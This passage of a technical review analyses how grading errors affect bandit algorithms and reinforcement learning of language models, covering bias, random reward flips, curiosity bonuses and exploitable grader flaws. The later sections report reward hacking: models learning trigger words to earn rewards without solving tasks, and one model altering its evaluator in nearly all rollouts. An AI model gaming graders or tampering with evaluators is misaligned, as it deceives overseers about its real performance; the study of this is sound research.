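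These guarantees are useful only if C grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the corruption averages 0.05 per round over 10,000 rounds, C is 500 and K·C is 1,000 for two options. With a gap of 0.1 between the options, an agent that always chose the worse one would also lose 1,000. The algorithms therefore suit a burst of fraud or a broken test that somebody soon repairs, but not a permanent fault in the grader, which makes C grow with every round.

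### A bias that stays

Suppose the options are again worth 0.6 and 0.5, but the grader adds 0.2 to the worse option's average, for example by accepting 40% of its wrong outputs. The worse option now scores 0.7. The graded rewards still satisfy every premise of the UCB1 proof, so the bound now limits how often the agent uses the truly better option, to at most about 11,000 times in a million rounds. In each remaining round, the agent loses 0.1 in true average reward.

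After 10,000 pulls of the overrated option, the margin is √(2 ln 10,000 / 10,000), or about 0.04. The resulting interval, 0.66 to 0.74, contains the average graded reward but is far from the true value of 0.5. More data only narrow the interval, without moving it toward 0.5. Thompson sampling fails in the same way, and after 10,000 pulls its distribution for this option has a standard deviation of only 0.005.

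How much harm a bias does depends on its size relative to the gap:

| Added to the worse option | Graded means (better, worse) | Guarantee over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.50 | at most 11,000 pulls of the worse option |
| 0.05 | 0.60, 0.55 | at most 44,000 pulls of the worse option |
| 0.09 | 0.60, 0.59 | none (the bound exceeds a million) |
| 0.20 | 0.60, 0.70 | at most 11,000 pulls of the better option |

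With a bias of up to 0.1, the agent only needs more data to find the right option, although it may need more than it will ever get if the bias is close to 0.1. With a larger bias, more data makes the agent choose the wrong option more consistently.

Research on *misspecified* bandits has made this distinction precise. There the error usually comes from the agent's own model, which may, for example, assume that rewards are a linear function of an option's features when they aren't. If the best linear function can be wrong by up to ε anywhere, a regret term of order ε·T is unavoidable. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) instead allows each option an error of at most a fraction ρ of its gap to the best option. With ρ = 0.5, an option that is 0.4 worse than the best can be wrong by 0.2, but one that is 0.02 worse can be wrong by only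 0.01, so the best option stays best. Liu and colleagues show that if ρ is small enough, a standard UCB algorithm for linear rewards achieves regret of order √T, so its average loss per round goes to zero.

By the same measure, the grader in the example is far outside the safe range, since it misjudges an option by 0.2 when the gap is 0.1. Nobody could discover this from the graded rewards alone, because the safe range depends on gaps in true reward.

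*Breaking the T^{3/4} Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs* (2026) finds the same kind of added regret when the reward estimates themselves are biased. If the bias is at most ε, it adds about ε per round to the regret of the paper's UCB algorithm, on top of the usual regret from exploration. At ε = 0.01, the added regret is on the order of 10,000 over a million rounds.

For linear bandits, *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) concludes that knowing the model is wrong, without knowing a limit on the error, is equivalent to having no model. If the limit is known, an algorithm can widen its confidence intervals to allow for it. In the biased example, an agent that knows its grader may be off by 0.2 would widen the interval for the overrated option to between 0.46 and 0.94. That interval contains the true value, but it also overlaps the better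 option's interval. Since the extra 0.2 never shrinks, the agent can't identify the better option by pulling both more often.

To escape the bias, the agent needs either some true scores or a known pattern in the errors. In *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025) study a case with no true scores. A hiring committee favours candidates who resemble its members, and the people it hires join the committee. Each group's average score is its true value multiplied by a factor that rises with that group's share of past hires. A group that is ahead early on therefore looks better the more often the committee chooses it. Faw et al. prove that UCB has regret proportional to the number of rounds in this setting.

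If the committee knew that a group's factor was exactly 0.1, dividing by it would restore the right mean but multiply the variance by 100. An elimination algorithm avoids this problem by choosing all remaining groups equally often. Their shares of past hires then converge, so their factors become nearly equal and comparisons between them become correct. Over a long enough run, this achieves logarithmic regret even when the factors are unknown. The method works because the bias depends on past choices, and it would not correct for a grader that always adds 0.2 to one option.

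With some true scores, even a badly biased grader becomes useful. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, combine scarce true rewards with cheap predictions from a machine learning model. Their estimate of an option's value is

average true reward − λ × (average prediction on the same cases − average prediction on a large pool of cases),

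where λ depends on how closely predictions and true rewards move together. Suppose 20 outputs of one option have an average true score of 0.55. The model gives those 20 an average of 0.78, but gives 0.70 to a large pool of similar outputs. The 20 were probably easier than usual, so with λ = 0.6 the estimate falls to about 0.50. If the model overrates everything from this option by 0.2, both of its averages contain the same 0.2 and the subtraction removes it.

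The predictions therefore reduce the variance of the estimate without changing its mean. If the correlation between predicted and true rewards is 0.8 and the pool is very large, the variance falls by 64%. Ji and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed rewards, this reduces regret however large the bias is. Ranking options by the predictions alone works only if the predictions already order them correctly. The bias also has to be stable. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026), which studies how to choose the language model that answers a query, warns that such substitute rewards may slow learning when their bias is hard to estimate.

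### Randomness that more data cannot remove

UCB1's margin measures uncertainty about an option's mean, not the spread of its individual rewards. A fair coin's ten-thousandth toss is as unpredictable as its first, but by then the agent has a good estimate of the coin's average. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses the standard terms *epistemic* for uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge and falls with more data, and *aleatoric* for randomness in the environment, which remains however much data the agent collects. A biased grader's error is neither, because it is constant and more data don't reduce it.

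Exploration goes wrong when an algorithm mistakes aleatoric uncertainty for epistemic. UCB1 avoids this by counting pulls, but counts are of little use in a video game or a maze, where the agent may never see exactly the same situation twice. Many algorithms instead give the agent a *curiosity bonus*, an extra reward for events that its own model predicted badly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments on this bonus alone (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018). The agents that used one kind of learned visual features outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games.

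The bonus in that study is based on −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to the outcome that occurred. For a door that always opens, p approaches 1 as the model learns, and the bonus vanishes. For a fair coin, p cannot average more than 0.5, so the bonus stays at about 0.69 per toss. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) explains that, in general, the bonus settles at the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how random it is.

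In the *noisy-TV problem*, an agent in a maze finds a television showing random images and can earn more curiosity bonus by watching it than by exploring. Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a 3D maze with a television that the agent controlled. Some bonuses exclude anything the agent's actions don't affect, which can filter out a screen that flickers by itself. This filter fails when the agent has a remote control, because its own button presses then cause the randomness.

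*Random network distillation* (RND) removes randomness from the prediction task. A fixed, randomly initialised network converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. Because the target is deterministic, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) expects errors mainly on observations unlike those seen before. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) interprets RND as a simple form of optimism, since the agent also learns to predict future novelty and seeks it out.

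But a random image is also a new observation. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent trained with PPO and RND spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noisy television as an agent trained to reach a goal without a novelty bonus. The television had a smaller effect on the success rate, which fell by about 11% for the RND agent and 8% for the other.

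A bonus that shrinks with the number of visits, like UCB1's margin, doesn't reward the same noise forever, but it doesn't steer the agent away from noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested such a bonus in a grid where some cells were predictable and others random, and late in training the agent still spent about 41% of its time outside the predictable region. Both *Beyond Noisy-TVs* and *Curiosity-Critic* favour rewarding *learning progress*, the reduction in prediction error. An agent earns this reward for a door only until it understands the door, and never earns it for a coin. Progress is hard to measure because the errors are noisy. A bonus based on one sample before and one after each update sometimes records an improvement on a random cell by chance, and *Curiosity-Critic* found that an agent using it can do worse than one that moves at random.

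## Random grading errors: slower learning or a lower final score

If random flips occur at the same rate for every option, a bandit algorithm needs more trials but still ranks the best option first. *Rate or Fate?* makes a similar claim about GRPO, that random grading errors change how fast the model learns (the rate) but not its final score (the fate), as long as Youden's J is above zero. The claim follows from a short derivation, whose premises show when random errors can lower the final score.

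### How fast wrong answers disappear

To keep the algebra short, suppose the policy has only two possible answers to a single task, one good and one bad. It gives the bad answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is its only parameter, so raising z makes the bad answer more likely.

1. A policy-gradient step changes z by the sampled answer's advantage times the slope of its log-probability, which is 1 − p for the bad answer and −p for the good one. The policy samples the bad answer with probability p, so the expected change in z is proportional to p(1 − p)·A_bad − (1 − p)p·A_good, or −p(1 − p)(A_good − A_bad), where A_good and A_bad are the average advantages of the two answers.
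2. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.
3. The average graded rewards of the two answers differ by J, and GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ(p). Hence A_good − A_bad = J/σ(p).

Putting these together, with η for the learning rate and t for the number of updates, gives

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)².

The standard deviation depends on the share of rollouts that pass, q = (1 − FNR) − J·p, through σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)).

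Apart from J and the minus sign, everything on the right is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the model learns the task.
- If J is 0, the expected change is zero, and p moves only through the luck of sampling.
- If J is below 0, p rises towards 1 and the model unlearns whatever it could do.

A real policy can be right or wrong in many ways. *Rate or Fate?* shows that this multiplies the speed of learning by a positive factor but doesn't change its direction. The factor depends on how the policy spreads its probability over the different ways of being right and wrong.

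### How long the delay is

Suppose the FPR and FNR are both 20%, so J is 0.6. If the policy fails a task half the time, half of its rollouts pass with either this grader or a perfect one. σ is therefore 0.5 in both cases, and learning is 60% as fast as with the perfect grader.

At p = 0.1, a perfect grader passes 90% of rollouts, so σ is 0.30. The noisy grader passes only 74%, which raises σ to about 0.44. Learning therefore runs at 0.6 × 0.30/0.44, or about 0.41, of its speed with a perfect grader. At p = 0.01, that fraction falls to 0.15. With a perfect grader, a wrong answer that is rare in its group gets a large negative advantage. With the noisy grader, about 70% of the rejected rollouts at p = 0.1 are correct, so a rejection is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong.

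*Rate or Fate?* estimates that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training required. By its own equation, that is about right for tasks of medium difficulty but too optimistic once the model gets most answers right. The paper's late-time formulas show the same thing. If the grader makes any false negatives, then for large t

p ≈ √(FNR(1 − FNR)) / (ηJt),

so halving the remaining errors takes twice as many updates. Without false negatives, p ≈ 4/(η²Jt²), and halving the errors takes only about 1.4 times as many. False positives alone don't change the exponent, because a policy that is nearly always right gives the grader few wrong answers to accept.

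Integrating the equation from p = 0.5 gives the whole delay, measured here in units of 1/η updates:

| Wrong answers remaining | Perfect grader | 20% errors of each kind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10.4 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 19.7 | 75 | 3.8 |

### When a delay becomes a lower score

Most training runs have a fixed budget. If both runs in this example stop when the clean run reaches 90% accuracy, the noisy run is at only 80%. If they stop when the clean run reaches 99%, the noisy run is at about 95%. An evaluation at either point would show a lower score for the noisy run, although according to the equation it would eventually reach the same accuracy.

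A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. *Rate or Fate?* shows that p settles where the penalty's pull towards the reference model balances the push from the rewards. Random errors weaken only the push. Suppose the reference model is wrong half the time, and the penalty is just strong enough that training with a perfect grader would settle at 10% wrong answers. With 20% errors of each kind, the balance equation implies that training settles at 19% instead, however long the run lasts.

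This may explain part of a result from El Mansouri and others that Gupta and Joshi report. El Mansouri and others trained with a KL penalty for a fixed number of epochs, and independent random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. These runs also lacked GRPO's usual clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points.

### Experiments at different values of J

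*Rate or Fate?* tested its prediction on the Python programming tasks described earlier. The experiment ran each program against the unit tests, then replaced the verdict at random according to a chosen FPR and FNR. Each setting had five training runs of 1,410 updates without a KL penalty, starting from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The table gives the share of 594 validation problems that the trained model solved on its first attempt.

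| J | FPR | FNR | Solved | Change from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The changes have the predicted signs and shrink as J falls. All the runs stopped at the same point, so they can't show whether the noisy models would have caught up, and the paper leaves the question open.

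The last row fits the theory less well. On any given task, the equation predicts an effect less than a third as strong in that run as in either run with J = 0.3. Accuracy should therefore have fallen more slowly than it rose in those runs, but the model lost almost all its ability. The paper suggests that long responses may be part of the cause. Its training software gives a reward of 0 to any response that exceeds the length limit, which adds false negatives and could make the real J more negative.

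Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments come closer to testing the effect on final reward, because training with a perfect grader had time to finish. Under that grader, their two models rose from a reward of roughly 0.2 to 0.9 in 500 steps. The researchers then added random errors of one kind at a time, at rates of 20% and 50%. Moderate noise delayed learning, but the final rewards were similar. Gupta and Joshi note one exception, a lower final reward for OLMo3-7B when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. The equation predicts the slowest finish for this kind of error, so 500 steps may have been too few.

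### Flipping a whole group

The derivation assumes that the grader errs independently on each rollout. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* mostly studied the opposite case, in which the grader errs on every rollout in a group or on none of them. The experiments trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, with 16 rollouts per problem and three unit tests for each program. The reward was the share of tests passed. Each time a problem came up, the experiment made a new random draw and, with probability f, inverted every test result in the group.

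In the earlier group with one correct program out of four, a whole-group flip turns the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 into 0, 1, 1, 1 and the advantages 1.73 and −0.58 into −1.73 and +0.58. Every flip reverses the advantages exactly, because it leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If A is the list of clean advantages, the expected list is

(1 − f)·A + f·(−A) = (1 − 2f)·A.

The factor 1 − 2f is J. At f = 0.2, the average push is 0.6 of the clean one at every stage of training, including the late stage where independent errors would reduce it to 0.41 or 0.15. Shared random errors are therefore the milder kind in this model. (The actual slowdown can differ, partly because Adam, the optimiser in these runs, rescales each step by the size of recent gradients.)

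The revised version of the paper reports the following validation rewards, measured by running the tests without noise. Each is the average of two fixed evaluations late in training, so it isn't inflated by picking the best checkpoint.

| Groups flipped | J | Runs | Reward | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.9 | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
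| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

At error rates up to 20%, the observed loss is under one point, but the intervals include losses of three or four points. The intervals also reflect only the variation between training runs on the same 90 validation problems, so they provide little information about how the models would do on new problems.

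The untrained model scored 0.487, so even with 40% of groups flipped, training kept about four fifths of the clean gain. Some of that gain may have come from learning to finish answers and put them in a code block, rather than from writing better code. Early responses often used up their token limit before giving an answer. The experiment never corrupted the −0.25 penalty for a response without a code block, so the model could learn both habits from a reliable signal at every noise rate. The paper's results can't show how much of the gain came from these habits and how much from better code.

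At a 50% error rate, the rewards carry no information about correctness on average, but the runs' scores still changed. Late scores had a standard deviation of 0.34, and their mean was below the untrained model's. Each group still produces a full-sized update in a random direction, so a single run can change a lot even when the expected change is zero.

### Independent flips do more harm

The same paper compared four ways of flipping 10% of test results. The table shows the reward at the last common evaluation, with the number of runs in brackets. GLM4 9B is an open model from a different developer.

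| What each random draw flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test, for all 16 rollouts | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All three tests, for one rollout | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| One test, for one rollout | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

A given program gets the same average reward in all four noisy cases, but the cases distort comparisons within the group differently. If all 16 programs are correct, as may happen late in training, flipping the whole group's rewards has no effect because they stay equal. If each reward instead has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, the group gets mixed rewards 81% of the time. If only one program is rejected, its advantage is about −3.8.

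When individual test results are flipped, one error lowers a correct program's reward only from 1 to 2/3. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so if that is the only error in the group, the program's advantage is again about −3.8. With 48 test results per group, more than 99% of groups contain at least one error. These false penalties fall equally on all correct programs and cancel out over many groups, but they still add noise to the updates.

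Flipping one test's result for the whole group can be harmless even when the programs differ. Suppose each program passes either all three tests or none. After the flip, correct programs score 2/3 and wrong ones 1/3, and normalisation gives exactly the same advantages as it would without the flip. The ranking reverses only if two or three tests are flipped at once, which happens in about 3% of groups at a 10% flip rate.

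For both models, the two settings with shared errors ended with higher scores than the two with errors that differ between rollouts, which is consistent with this reasoning. But the evidence is weak, because most settings had only one or two runs and the lead in one of the GLM4 comparisons was only half a point.

### Forty per cent flips, and a collapse at thirty

The best-known evidence that training tolerates random errors comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They flipped rewards question by question, so all responses to an affected question received the wrong reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.85% in clean training. It kept 95% of the clean gain even though the overall J was only 0.2. With 50% of questions flipped, J was 0 and the model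 learned nothing.

The equation for a single task can't fully account for this. If a question stays flipped throughout training, its J is −1, and the model should unlearn the correct answer. Accuracy can still rise because a language model uses the same parameters for every question, so skills it learns on the correctly graded 60% carry over to the rest. The overall J reflects the balance between correctly graded and flipped questions. Whether the correctly graded majority outweighs the rest also depends on how much the questions have in common, which J doesn't measure.

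One result in the same experiments contradicts the sign rule. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when trained with 30% of questions flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

A partial explanation from *Mirage or Method?* (2025) is that tolerance of noisy rewards depends on how well the model already fits the task. Qwen2.5-7B, which is strong at mathematics, still performed reasonably well at it under noisy rewards. A model that already has the skill may need only a weak signal to start using it reliably, while one without it has to learn it from the rewards. The 40% result is therefore probably close to a best case.

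Unlike flipped rewards, which favour all wrong answers to a question equally, a wrong answer key favours one particular wrong answer. Zhu and Kang used a model's own wrong answers as keys and found that training on this data gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on clean data. The model's average reward was 149% higher on the noisy data than on the clean data. They describe this as a confirmation loop, in which training rewards the model for mistakes it was already inclined to make.

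### Extra rollouts don't close the gap

If random errors only slow learning, more computation should compensate for them. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, a 2026 ICML paper, tested this by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It added random false positives and negatives to the reward and varied the number of rollouts per prompt. The gap in validation accuracy between noisy and clean training persisted, and the benefit of additional rollouts diminished sharply. The paper concludes that computation can't simply replace a better grader.

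This counts against the practical advice in *Rate or Fate?*, which lists extra rollouts and extra training steps as ways to catch up. It is weaker evidence against the equation, which doesn't contain the group size. More rollouts make each update less erratic, but the model still takes the same number of steps at nearly the same average speed. At a pass rate of 50%, a group of eight produces about 93% of the advantage gap that an unlimited group would. The equation predicts that the model would catch up in a longer run, and varying the number of rollouts doesn't test that.

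### False positives or false negatives

The two studies also differ on which kind of error is worse. In *Rate or Fate?*, the run with only false negatives scored 16.0%, compared with 14.6% for the run with only false positives at the same J. In the GSM8K experiments, false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did.

*Rate or Fate?* presents its result as support for its late-time formulas, but those formulas favour the run without false negatives. The result more likely comes from early in training, because the untrained model failed 87% of the time. At that failure rate and J = 0.3, J/σ(p) is about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives. If the grader never accepts a wrong program, each rare pass identifies a correct one, whereas a grader that accepts 70% of wrong programs hides the correct ones among them. For groups of eight, as in the experiment,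 the advantage of having only false negatives shrinks from a factor of 2.3 to about 1.25.

The variance of the rewards with only false positives exceeds the variance with only false negatives by J(1 − J)(2p − 1). The equation therefore predicts that false positives slow learning more than false negatives do when the policy is wrong more than half the time, and less when it is mostly right. This would reconcile the two studies if the models in the GSM8K experiments solved most of the problems for much of their training. That is plausible for grade-school mathematics, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

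*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also varied the false negative rate (FNR) and the false positive rate (FPR) separately, in a grid of 25 settings. Its revised version no longer supports a general preference for precision (the share of accepted rollouts that are right) over recall (the share of right rollouts that the grader accepts). The grid couldn't have revealed such a preference. In each group, the experiment turned all passes into fails with probability FNR and, in a separate random decision, turned all fails into passes with probability FPR. If only one of these changes happens, all rewards in the group are equal and the advantages vanish. If both happen, the advantages reverse. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the probability of each outcome unchanged, apart from a negligible effect of the format penalty.

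Any difference between settings with swapped error rates must therefore come almost entirely from chance. The best reward was 0.860 with an FNR of 50% and an FPR of 15%, and 0.886 with the rates swapped. Each setting had a single run, so even a gap of 2.6 points in this grid is no evidence of which error is worse.

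## Grading errors that the agent can learn to trigger

A systematic false positive often has a *trigger*, a property of the rollout that makes the grader accept it, such as a shortcut that the tests don't detect. A policy that learns to produce the trigger scores higher without getting better at the task. A policy can't learn to cause random false positives, because they have no trigger.

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, so whether a flaw is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the grader. For example, suppose the tests for a median function contain only lists of odd length. They accept programs that return the middle element of the sorted list, which is wrong for lists of even length. This flaw is exploitable if the model already writes such programs in 10% of its attempts.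 The same tests would also accept a program that fails only on lists of 7,918 elements, but models don't write such programs. Training can reinforce an error even if the policy has no information about the flaw. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that training needs only the grader's scores, not its source code.

A policy can learn to avoid systematic false negatives, as in the example of the rejected comments, while still answering correctly. With an exploitable false positive, the grader rewards the trigger whether or not the answer is correct, so a policy that always produces the trigger gets no extra reward for correct answers.

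### Sampling finds right answers and grading mistakes

Reinforcement learning can reinforce a right answer only after the policy has sampled it. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, an untrained Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of arithmetic problems in one attempt, but when given 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 86.2% at least once. Repeated sampling also produces responses that the grader wrongly accepts.

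Suppose a trigger appears in 1 of 10,000 rollouts. An audit of 500 rollouts before training would miss it 95% of the time. Training draws far more. At 256 rollouts per step, 200 steps produce 51,200 rollouts, and the probability that the trigger appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^51,200 ≈ 0.994.

On average it appears about five times. How strongly GRPO reinforces it depends on the rest of the group. If only one of G rollouts gets a reward of 1, the mean is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, so the advantage of that rollout is

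A = (1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1).

In a group of G = 16 rollouts, a single passing rollout gets an advantage of about 3.9, the largest possible with pass-or-fail rewards. If 12 of the 16 pass, each gets only 0.58. A false positive is therefore reinforced most strongly on hard tasks, where the policy produces no correct answers that would lower its advantage. The first correct solution to a hard problem also gets 3.9, and nothing in the graded reward distinguishes it from a false positive.

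One large push doesn't make a rare trigger common, though. Take the two-answer model from the analysis of random errors, and let f be the small probability of the trigger on a task that the policy otherwise always fails. About G·f of the groups contain the trigger, each of these changes the policy's parameter by about √(G − 1)/G, and f changes by f times as much. Hence

df/dt ≈ η · √(G − 1) · f².

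With G = 16, doubling the trigger's frequency takes about 13 units of time (1/η updates) if it starts at 1%, and about 1,300 if it starts at 1 in 10,000. A policy with a perfect grader needed about 20 of the same units to reduce its wrong answers from 50% to 1%. The agent is almost certain to find a grading error in a long run, but training can take much longer to reinforce the trigger unless it starts out common or training favours it for another reason. Larger groups, which developers use to find right answers to hard problems, speed up learning of both right answers and the trigger.

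### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues built different flaws into a grader and compared the results. Each problem required adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier, sampling four responses to each of 64 new problems per step.

Each run had one kind of error. Besides random errors, the researchers tested graders that accepted wrong answers close to the right one, graders that accepted any response containing a chosen word, and graders that rejected right answers with or without a common formatting marker. They then measured how often each trained model gave the right answer in one attempt (pass@1) on 500 new problems:

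| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
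| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the grader penalised the marker, for example, the model first stopped using it and then learned arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect grader. Even a grader that rejected every right answer in English only caused a longer delay. OLMo's result of 84.6% is less reassuring, since the model was still nine points behind after 500 steps.

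"Certainly" caused a *plateau*. The models added the word to the start of ordinary solutions, most of them correct. Once every response contained it, every reward was 1, so all advantages were zero and learning stopped. Qwen still found at least one right answer in 16 attempts on 90.0% of problems, compared with 91.0% after clean training, but it was less reliable on a single attempt. Some of its gain over the untrained model may come from choosing likely words more often rather than from better arithmetic. Lowering the untrained model's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6, which also makes it choose likely words more often, raised its pass@1 from 20.6% to 53.3%.

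Rewarding every response that contained "python" caused a *collapse*. The models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, since they couldn't run it. The grader still accepted right answers without the word, but they disappeared because working through the problem succeeded only about one time in five early in training. That approach therefore received a reward of about 0.2 on average, while a response containing "python" always received 1. Training moved the policy towards using the word, and once all responses did, they all received the same reward, so nothing moved the policy back. With 16 attempts, Qwen now found a right answer on only 4.0% of problems, down from 86.2% before training.

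The same three outcomes appeared in repeats with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Which triggers take over

The two keywords put the same kind of flaw into the grader, yet the results differ by more than 50 points. Egashira and colleagues explain this with *conditional advantage*, which measures whether responses that contain the trigger tend to be right. They took responses from the untrained model, computed each one's advantage under perfect grading, A*, and averaged it over the set S_t of responses that contain trigger t:

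C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S_t.

C is positive if responses with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. The researchers then trained about 60 OLMo models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. The paper describes four of them in detail:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | C | Final true reward | Learned behaviour |
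|---|---|---|---|---|
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Correct solutions without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeats the instructions and gives no answer |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | Solves the sum using the phrase |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | Solves the sum using the phrase |

When C is negative, rewards for right answers make the trigger less common, while false positives make it more common. A rare trigger tends to die out, but a frequent one can become dominant and cause a collapse. When C is positive, both effects make the trigger more common, so even a rare one can spread. Training then usually plateaus, because the trigger comes with behaviour that helps solve the task.

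Gupta and Joshi summarise this by relating the drop in accuracy to C multiplied by the trigger's initial frequency. This product is the average push that perfect grading would give the trigger across all rollouts. Its values, in table order, are −0.008, −0.017, 0.011 and 0.033. A negative value points to a possible collapse, which is more likely the further the value is below zero, and a positive value points to a plateau. But the product doesn't give the size of the drop, since the cases with 0.011 and 0.033 ended with similar rewards and the case with −0.008 showed no visible harm. Egashira and colleagues themselves treat C and the initial frequency separately.

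Initial error rates and Youden's J are much less informative. OLMo got about 16% of problems right before training. If every response containing "reason step by" was wrong, the initial false-positive rate was still at most about 15%, and J was at least 0.85. That grader destroyed the model's ability, while random false positives with a J of 0.5 left it at 87.4%. The argument from J assumes that error rates stay constant, but here training increased the false-positive rate. The comparison between symmetric and one-sided tolerances has a similar explanation. Accepting answers on only one side of the right one halves the range of wrong answers that pass, but it steadily pushes the model to over- or underestimate.

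The flaw that ruined the other two models had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, because it never wrote "python" during training. But this model collapsed at most of the tolerances tested when the grader accepted nearly right answers, perhaps because it could already produce such answers.

Some triggers are hard to exploit. When the grader accepted any response whose length fell in a certain range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the errors only slowed learning. An unreliable trigger also does less damage. When the trigger "python" produced a false positive 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps, and at 50% neither model exploited it. This makes sense if the models improve at arithmetic quickly enough, because solving the sum earns more reward than using the trigger once the models solve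 it more often than the trigger works.

Using the perfect grader in one of every ten steps also helped, and most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it in every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed grader then accepted every answer, so all the remaining learning signal came from the perfect grader.

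### Evidence from graders in use

The experiments on sums used artificial flaws, but Gupta and Joshi report similar outcomes with graders that researchers had not altered. With one judge model, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to responses with no solution. With another, 94% of responses became the same few words. In a third experiment, the reward from a deterministic checker for logic problems kept rising after about step 250, while true reward stopped rising. When agents could alter the evaluator, one model did so in 99.9% of rollouts and solved 1.2% of its programming tasks.

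A model's earlier training also matters. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, six models first imitated example solutions, of which only 1.2% exploited the grader. Two of these models began exploiting it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Of eight models trained without the examples, two learned to exploit the grader, but their true reward only levelled off. Another study put eight biases into judge models. Policies took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of the biases and never exploited the other two.

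Leaky unit tests can do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, with five 400-step runs for each of two graders. One grader used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred different tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the model trained with more tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75.

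About half of the false positives were programs that were actually incorrect, but the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training probably selected mistakes the model was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests. Zhang studied small models on short tasks and makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

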